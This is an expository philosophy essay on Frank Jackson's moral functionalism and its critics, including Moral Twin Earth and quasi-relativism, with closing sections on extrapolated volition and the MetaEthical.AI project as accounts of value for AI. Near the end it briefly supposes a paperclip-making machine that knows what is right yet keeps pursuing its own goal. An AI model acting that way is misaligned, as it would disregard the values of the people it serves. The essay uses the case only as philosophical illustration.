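Moore argued that when we know an act maximises happiness, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good, but we can't sensibly ask whether a good act is good. He concluded that "good" doesn't mean "maximises happiness", and he thought the same test would rule out any definition of "good" in other terms. If he was correct, the test should also rule out Jackson's definition of "right".

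Jackson replies that a true analysis may be far from obvious. Hatzimoysis gives the example that 9, 38, 11, 35, 1, 12, 8, 6, 3, 5 and 17 add up to 145. We can sensibly doubt this until we check it, even though it could not have been false and checking it requires no experiment. A definition that includes all of mature folk morality would be much longer than this sum.

Hatzimoysis thinks the analogy with arithmetic fails because both sides of the sum are obviously about numbers, whereas philosophers disagree about whether moral and descriptive words stand for the same kind of thing, or whether moral words stand for anything at all. He is right that arithmetic can't show that Jackson's definition is true. But the analogy does block Moore's inference from an open question to a difference in meaning, which is all Jackson needs it to do.

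The question also seems open because the definition doesn't specify which property fills the rightness role. Even someone who had mastered the definition could wonder whether maximising happiness is rightness.

Hatzimoysis also objects that if Jackson is right, someone who says that rightness is protecting your friends and harming your enemies is misusing language, and that a meaningful opinion then becomes meaningless. This doesn't follow, because a false claim can still be meaningful. If a pupil adds some numbers incorrectly and says they come to 146, we still understand the claim.

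### Moral belief and motivation

Moral judgements usually affect what people want to do. Non-cognitivists explain this by saying that the judgement is something like a desire. In *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995), Jackson and Pettit held that "this is fair" expresses a belief. They had to explain why the belief is connected with motivation, since someone could apparently believe that an act has the property that fills the rightness role and not care.

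As van Roojen explains their answer, someone can hold such a belief in two ways. The first is intellectual. The person has all the concepts in the analysis and explicitly agrees that the act satisfies it, but may have no desire to do the act. The second is to be disposed to think and act as the analysis says. Someone who holds the belief this way treats similar cases alike, regards fairer options as more likely to be right, and tends to want and choose right options. For this person, the link with motivation isn't a coincidence, because a tendency to want right options is part of holding the belief in this way.

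Jackson and Pettit hold that the normal way of believing that an act is right includes a desire. This allows for people who sincerely call an act right and remain unmoved, and it explains why they are unusual. But non-cognitivists may say that it gives them most of what they wanted, since they always thought that moral judgement normally includes a desire. The two sides still disagree about whether the desire is part of a belief about a property or whether the judgement would be complete without the property.

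### The usefulness of moral language and the conditions for realism

Jackson also defends his account by asking what moral words are for. In his chapter in Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), he notes that people who live together, unlike Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, often can't all do what they like. Two patients may both want to see the doctor first. They could fight, but if one says "Your illness is more serious, so the doctor ought to see you first", that often settles the matter.

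Jackson and Pettit (2023) compare moral words to the platform numbers at Penn Station, which are useful because each number goes with a particular platform. They infer that moral words probably pick out something too. If these words are to help people cooperate, there must be properties that communities benefit from promoting, people must be able to reason about those properties, and beliefs about them must influence what people do. These conditions match the input, internal role and output clauses.

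But words can be useful without describing the world correctly. A shared belief in a god who punishes cheats might settle many quarrels even if no such god exists. Jackson and Pettit could answer that "forbidden by the god" would still pick out a real class of acts, such as those that make cooperation harder. That seems fair, but it shows only that moral words pick out some real difference between acts. The difference must also fit folk morality closely enough to count as the difference between right and wrong.

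Moral functionalism isn't automatically a form of moral realism. If no properties fit the clauses, the Ramsey sentence is false and nothing is right. Jackson and Pettit describe how an error theorist could use their definition to reach this conclusion, by insisting on an output clause requiring anyone who believes an act has the property to want someone to do it. If no property meets this requirement, nothing is right. J. L. Mackie's error theory rests partly on similarly demanding clauses, although Jackson and Pettit note that he went on to discuss substantive ethical questions in the same book.

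Jackson and Pettit prefer to relax a clause when nothing satisfies it exactly. People once thought that atoms were impossible to split. When physicists split them, people still believed in atoms but required them only to be very hard to split. They think we could adjust moral words similarly, so the Ramsey sentence only has to be nearly true.

*Platitudes and Metaphysics* (2005) describes this policy as a search for the "best deserver", the thing that satisfies most of the role or its most important parts. To apply it, we have to decide how important each clause is, which the paper calls "more of an art than a science". Physicists had an otherwise successful theory of atoms to guide them, but in ethics people may disagree about which clause they can give up. Someone who thinks that moral duties bind us whatever we want may say that a property without that feature isn't rightness.

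### Do the clauses pick out one property?

Michael Smith's permutation problem, from *The Moral Problem*, is that too little may remain of folk morality once we remove all the moral words. Colour words show how this can happen. Suppose all we know is that orange lies between red and yellow. If we replace the three colour words with variables, we can no longer tell red from yellow, because the sentence stays true if they swap places.

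The same thing happens with the internal role clause in the two-term theory. "No act has both x1 and x2" treats the two variables alike, so it doesn't distinguish right from wrong. The output clause, "People tend to avoid acts they believe have x2," helps because it applies only to x2. But being cheap (as x1) and being expensive (as x2) satisfy both clauses, since no act is both and people tend to avoid acts they believe are expensive. If the theory had only these two clauses, buying a bus ticket could count as right because it is cheap.

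The input clauses rule this out because killings are not typically expensive. They can do so because "killing" isn't a moral word, so it stays in the theory when we remove the moral words. If "murder" means wrongful killing, we would have to remove it too. Input clauses can therefore solve the permutation problem if people share enough of them.

Hatzimoysis thinks all moral outlooks may share only trivial claims, such as "The just person does the morally right thing", which has very little content once we remove "just" and "right". If we add more substantial claims, we start to favour some moral theories over others. Brandom similarly worries that Jackson leaves so much about folk morality open that it's hard to see what gives his claim its content. But "killing is typically wrong" isn't trivial, and both utilitarians and Kantians accept it, since "typically" leaves room for exceptions.

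Clauses that leave so much room lead to another problem. Williamson objects that Jackson's definition assumes that only one sequence of properties satisfies folk morality. If folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some properties satisfy it, several different sequences may satisfy it. Two pairs of properties seem to satisfy the two-term theory:

- x1 is raising overall happiness, and x2 is lowering it.
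- x1 is injuring nobody against their will, and x2 is injuring somebody against their will.

Keeping a promise typically raises happiness and injures nobody, while killing typically lowers happiness and injures somebody against their will. No act can have both properties in either pair, and people tend to avoid acts they believe lower happiness or injure others. Suppose that a surgeon kills one unwilling patient and uses his organs to save five others, and that this raises overall happiness. The surgeon's act raises happiness, which is x1 in the happiness pair, so by the definition it is right. It also injures somebody against their will, which is x2 in the injury pair, so it is wrong as well, although the theory says that no act is both.

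In the 1995 paper, Jackson and Pettit required the properties to be the *only* ones that fit. This removes the contradiction, but because two pairs fit, no act is right or wrong, not even keeping an ordinary promise. We could exclude the happiness pair by adding the clause "killing one patient to save five others is wrong", but utilitarians may reject this clause even after careful reflection. And if we also keep the clause "raising overall happiness is always right", no pair fits.

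Van Roojen points out that the number of rival properties that fit the moral roles may also depend on where we draw the line between moral and non-moral words. If words such as "reason" and "rational" count as evaluative, we must replace them with variables too, and more properties may then fit. If we keep them, we may not have reduced moral properties to natural ones.

Jackson and Pettit allow that there may be "a degree of indeterminacy" about which moral theory is true. A natural way to apply this is to count an act as right only if it has x1 in every pair that fits. Keeping an ordinary promise then counts as right, while the surgeon's act counts as neither right nor wrong. But Robinson expects the moralities that people might reach after reflection to differ over many of the questions that divide people today. If so, this definition would often fail to settle the disputes that people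 most want settled.

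## Beings with a different morality, and accounts of value proposed for AI

Jackson's definition relies on a single folk morality, and he expects that people who keep reflecting would end up sharing one. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons ask what happens if there are two folk moralities. They first used their thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, against Cornell realists such as Richard Boyd, and in 2009 against Jackson.

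The name comes from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local replies "Water is not H2O", many philosophers think both statements are true because the speakers are talking about different stuff. Once the two realise this, they have nothing left to argue about.

On Moral Twin Earth the difference lies in folk morality. Its people use "good" and "right" when they reason about well-being, they normally tend to do what they call right, and they usually let such judgements override other considerations. But suppose that our folk morality mostly judges acts by their outcomes, while theirs gives more weight to duties that hold whatever the outcome. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat* (2024), imagine a meeting between Sonya, who comes from Earth, and Kano, who comes from the other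 planet. Sonya says "Giving to charity is obligatory" and Kano says "Giving to charity is not obligatory". Each statement is true according to the speaker's own folk morality. The argument against Jackson then goes like this:

1. Sonya's and Kano's communities have similar but distinct folk moralities.
2. If Jackson is right, a moral word gets its meaning from its role in the speaker's folk morality.
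3. So "obligatory" means one thing when Sonya uses it and another when Kano does, and it picks out different properties.
4. So Sonya and Kano don't contradict each other, and both may be speaking truly.
5. People who don't contradict each other have no real disagreement.
6. But Sonya and Kano do seem to have a real disagreement.
7. So Jackson is wrong about what moral words mean.

The case needs the two moralities to be similar, because otherwise we might not think that Sonya and Kano disagree. Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an act "right" only if it raises the heart rate, and who say that doing "obligatory" things builds muscle. We would conclude that they were talking about exercise. But if the moralities are too similar, the same property may fit both roles best, and then "obligatory" refers to the same property on both planets. It isn't obvious that any pair of moralities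 avoids both problems. Elliott and Isserow assume for the sake of argument that some pair does, and we will do the same in the rest of this discussion.

### Verbal disputes

Jackson and Pettit accept that some moral disputes may turn out to be verbal, and they consider this a significant drawback. Someone who hears that a boxer "lost on a TKO" can agree without knowing what a TKO is, by trusting people who know about boxing. Jackson and Pettit say that we want more than this from moral agreement and disagreement. But if reflection leaves us with several moral theories that only partly overlap, they expect real disagreement on many issues and merely verbal disagreement on others.

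They reply that every theory of moral language faces this possibility, because what anyone means by a word is an empirical matter. An expressivist, who thinks that calling something good expresses a favourable attitude, has to check that other speakers use "good" to express the same attitude. A follower of Moore has to check that other speakers use "good" to pick out the same non-natural property.

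This is a good reply to the complaint that moral functionalism can't guarantee shared meanings, but a weaker one to Horgan and Timmons, who tell us all the relevant facts about Kano's planet. Given those facts, an expressivist will conclude that Kano and Sonya disagree, because they use "obligatory" to express the same kind of commitment but apply it to different acts. A moral functionalist will conclude that their words differ in meaning. Their dispute doesn't look verbal, though any theory may have to count some disputes as verbal.

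### Disagreement without shared meanings

Elliott and Isserow accept that Sonya and Kano mean different things but deny that this makes their dispute verbal. If Kano seems to say that torturing puppies for fun is fine, and Sonya then learns that his planet uses "torture" to mean playing with something, their dispute was verbal. But suppose he defends torturing "conscious" beings for fun, and his planet uses "conscious" to mean able to speak. Sonya has misunderstood him, but they still disagree, because he thinks it is fine to torture conscious beings who can speak and she doesn't.

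Two people can disagree even when everything they say is true. Suppose a match is due to start when it next rains. Kano sees storm clouds to the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both remarks could be true if there are other clouds to the west, but she is plainly disagreeing with him, because she expects the wind to carry his clouds away.

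Elliott and Isserow think the charity dispute is similar. Sonya believes that moral obligations usually give people especially weighty reasons to act, so she infers that there are usually weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity. Kano believes the same about what *he* calls obligations, but he doesn't think giving is one of them, so he infers that there are usually no such reasons. "Reason" isn't a moral word on either planet. Sonya and Kano therefore hold contradictory beliefs about reasons, although their statements about what is "obligatory" don't conflict.

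This works if "reason" means the same on both planets. Elliott and Isserow argue that it could, since even a society of purely self-interested people with no morality might weigh reasons. But someone who likes Jackson's method may want to define "reason" by its role too, and Sonya's and Kano's communities may give it different roles. Elliott and Isserow reply that if two theories of reasons connect with the non-normative world in similar ways but differ on which acts there is reason to do, they will probably also conflict about what that world is like.

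That seems too quick. If the connection is that people tend to do what they think they have most reason to do, then Sonya's theory predicts that people on Earth will tend to give to charity, Kano's predicts that people on his planet won't, and both predictions can be true. The theories conflict only if they make claims about the same people. In a passage that Robinson quotes, Jackson suggests that to believe something is right is partly to believe that "it is what we would in ideal circumstances desire", and this clause might supply such a claim. Sonya and Kano have something to disagree about if "we" covers both planets, but they may not if each of them uses it only for their own people.

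### The charge of chauvinism

Horgan and Timmons also call Jackson's view "objectionably human-centered". They think it builds human folk morality into moral concepts, so that beings with another folk morality would lack our moral concepts and could not understand us.

Elliott and Isserow convincingly answer the point about understanding. Jackson's definitions contain no moral words, so Sonya can understand Kano's theory without accepting it, by supposing that some properties are related in the way it describes. If people could understand only the folk morality they grew up with, they could never consider whether it was mistaken.

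Whether Kano's concepts count as *moral* is a separate question. Jackson could say they do, because they play much the same role in the lives of Kano's people as ours do in our own. But then having a moral concept would depend on that practical similarity and not on sharing our folk morality.

### Robinson's quasi-relativism

Robinson thinks that something like the Moral Twin Earth problem already arises among humans. If reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same moral theory, Jackson would relativise rightness to moral communities, but Robinson points out that none of us knows who would end up sharing our theory. So when two people argue about whether assisted dying is right, neither can tell whether they really disagree or just mean different things by "right".

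Robinson's alternative, which he calls quasi-relativism, separates the conditions for applying a concept from the consequences of applying it, which include attitudes, emotions and actions. One person thinks ending a human life is always wrong, and another thinks it can be right if it prevents suffering and respects the patient's wishes. Robinson allows that they may have different concepts of rightness, in which case they don't strictly contradict each other. But each wants to use their own concept to decide what to permit and whom to blame, and both concepts can't have that role at once. People who argue about whether a divan is a sofa, however, can usually each keep their own usage.

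Robinson's account explains why the dispute continues after both sides have made their meanings clear. But he thinks that in some cases there is no neutral standpoint from which to say who is correct, and he describes his view as partly non-cognitivist. Jackson would find this view hard to adopt because he uses the practical role of moral words to help identify a property. Robinson doubts that the role can do this, because Jackson's output clauses mostly describe the effects of moral *judgements*. If I judge that someone is dangerous, I will be careful around him whether or not he is.

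### Which "ought" to act on

Suppose a traveller knows exactly what both moralities require. She knows that she ought to kill one person to save five, and that she ought-twin not to, where "ought-twin" is the other planet's counterpart of "ought". Clarke-Doane argues that she can still wonder what to do. She can't settle the matter by noting that she ought to do what she ought to do, because it is just as true that she ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

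Clarke-Doane presents this argument against Williamson's realism about value, but he thinks it applies to every view on which moral claims state facts. Some realists might reply that "ought" picks out a more natural property than "ought-twin", meaning one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund about two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. If the foods one community likes all happened to contain a particular chemical element, its word might pick out the more natural property, but nobody would conclude that this community had better taste.

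Another reply uses Jackson's output clauses, according to which people who believe they ought to do something tend to do it. Perhaps, then, the traveller's moral knowledge already gives her an answer. Clarke-Doane rejects replies of this kind because his argument concerns what she should decide, not what will move her. The other planet's morality has output clauses too. If she grew up on Earth, she will probably feel drawn to do what she ought to do, but she can notice this feeling and still ask whether to act on it.

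Jackson and Pettit could say that someone who believes, in the normal, practical way, that she ought to kill the one is already disposed to do it. Clarke-Doane considers a similar proposal, that knowing what we ought to do *is* settling what to do. He replies that if "settling" names a factual relation, there is also a settling-twin relation, and the traveller can ask which of the two to rely on. If it means making a commitment, then a commitment answers the question of what to do, as non-cognitivists have said.

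So Jackson can't answer Clarke-Doane by appealing to the output clauses. But he can solve the location problem without answering him, because solving it requires saying which properties moral properties are, not showing that knowledge of them settles every decision. Clarke-Doane's argument doesn't favour non-naturalism either, because a non-natural "ought" could have a non-natural twin. Clarke-Doane even doubts that we need moral knowledge to decide what to do. To decide to help a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can reach him, but not that helping would be good. Jackson made a similar point against non-naturalists.

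### Extrapolated volition

Writers on AI have considered a machine that might know all about human morality without being motivated by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed an account of rightness called extrapolated volition. Its closest antecedents in academic philosophy include Jackson's moral functionalism, Rawls's reflective equilibrium, and theories that define a person's good by what an ideally informed adviser would want. Yudkowsky says he worked out his position himself and looked for similar views in philosophy afterwards.

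In a simple example of extrapolation, a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge. You find lemonade but no orange juice, so you bring the lemonade, because your friend would have asked for it if they had known what you know. Yudkowsky's account of rightness extends this to a person's whole way of making decisions. It is based on what they would decide if they knew more, had time to consider more arguments, understood themselves better and had more self-control.

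On this account, rightness is the output of a very complicated function of possible states of the world. Counting is a simpler function of this kind, which takes a table with six apples and returns six. The function for rightness begins with what we now value and allows for arguments that would change our minds. It also includes our standards for telling good arguments from manipulation, so a flashing pattern that scrambled someone's brain would not count as a reason to revise their values. Hatzimoysis objected that Jackson couldn't require debate to be "open and fair" without using normative words. Extrapolated volition is meant to avoid this difficulty by using the standards people already have, though someone would still have to identify those standards correctly.

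If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would not become right, because your *actual* mind fixes the function. After the pill, you would want something other than what is right. The account is therefore less subjective than it first appears, because although people's minds determine what they mean by "right", changing their minds doesn't change which acts the word, as they now use it, applies to.

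Extrapolated volition starts from one person's mind at one moment, not from a morality a community shares. If two neighbours would reach different values after extrapolation, they already mean different things by "right", and the Moral Twin Earth problem arises between them. Yudkowsky hopes that humans have enough in common to avoid most such cases, much as Jackson hopes that reflection would lead people to agree.

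The account openly gives up the idea that moral knowledge must motivate whoever has it. A machine built only to make paperclips could work out what is right and go on making paperclips, without making a mistake in reasoning or disagreeing with us about what is right. Jackson's output clauses allow for such a machine because they describe what *people* tend to do. In another passage that Robinson quotes, Jackson offers to call something a moral belief only if a favourable attitude comes with it. By that standard the machine would have no moral beliefs, but it would still know which acts have the property we call rightness.

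*Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises Jackson as an example of a philosopher who disputes the definitions of moral terms. Two people can easily stop arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there, once one says that "sound" means vibrations and the other says that it means an experience. The essay suggests that people resist doing the same with moral words because they use those words to persuade. This is probably partly right, but Sonya and Kano could both replace "obligatory" with a full definition and still have to decide whether to give to charity.

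### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to specify a goal for an AI precisely enough to write it as a computer program. Philosophy, as Ku sees it, is mostly either conceptual analysis that turns an unclear question into a well-defined one, or reasoning about what we ought to do, feel or believe. Ku (2019), in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, outlines a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

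1. Take a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.
2. Find the decision algorithm that each brain implements, which means matching its physical states with beliefs and preferences. If we let the brain run for a moment and then translate its state, we must get the same result as if we translate first and then run the algorithm. The match should also describe the brain's workings compactly and make the person's beliefs and choices as coherent as possible.
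3. Work out each person's rational values. To do this, simulate every way the person might develop and combine the values they would reach. Developments count for more if they better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value, keep closer to who the person was, and are more likely.
4. Translate these values from the terms in each person's head into preferences about the world, so that different people's values are comparable.
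5. Combine everyone's values with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many sets of preferences into one.

The procedure assumes unlimited computation and the complete causal model. Nobody has either, so Ku's program defines an ideal for a real system to approximate. Ku wrote automated tests for about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one.

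Readers found problems at several steps. One asked how the program could tell a distortion of someone's values from a matter of taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change that doesn't come from the person's own standards for deciding what to value. This test is clear only if the second step has identified those standards correctly. Another reader pointed out that a ranking of outcomes isn't enough for a machine to choose between the middle outcome and a 50/50 chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and proposed ranking gambles as well as outcomes.

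In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku describes the approach as functionalist and "neo-descriptivist" and draws on David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Judea Pearl, but doesn't cite Jackson. Like Jackson, who took the method from Lewis, Ku identifies things by the roles they play. Both also hold that part of a word's meaning is a rule for what the word would pick out in each possible world. But Jackson uses roles to define moral words, whereas Ku uses them to identify beliefs and desires and then derives what people should do from their own standards.

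Ku doesn't believe that any norms apply to all possible agents, and expects human values to overlap without matching exactly. MetaEthical.AI therefore doesn't need to rely, as Jackson does, on people's moral views converging, because its social welfare function can produce a compromise between people who would never agree. But the compromise depends on whose brains go into the model. A machine that used only brains from Earth might give to charity, but might not if it also used brains from Kano's planet. The compromise also may not match what anyone means by "obligatory", since Sonya thinks that people should give to charity whether or not a fair combination of everyone's values would favour it.
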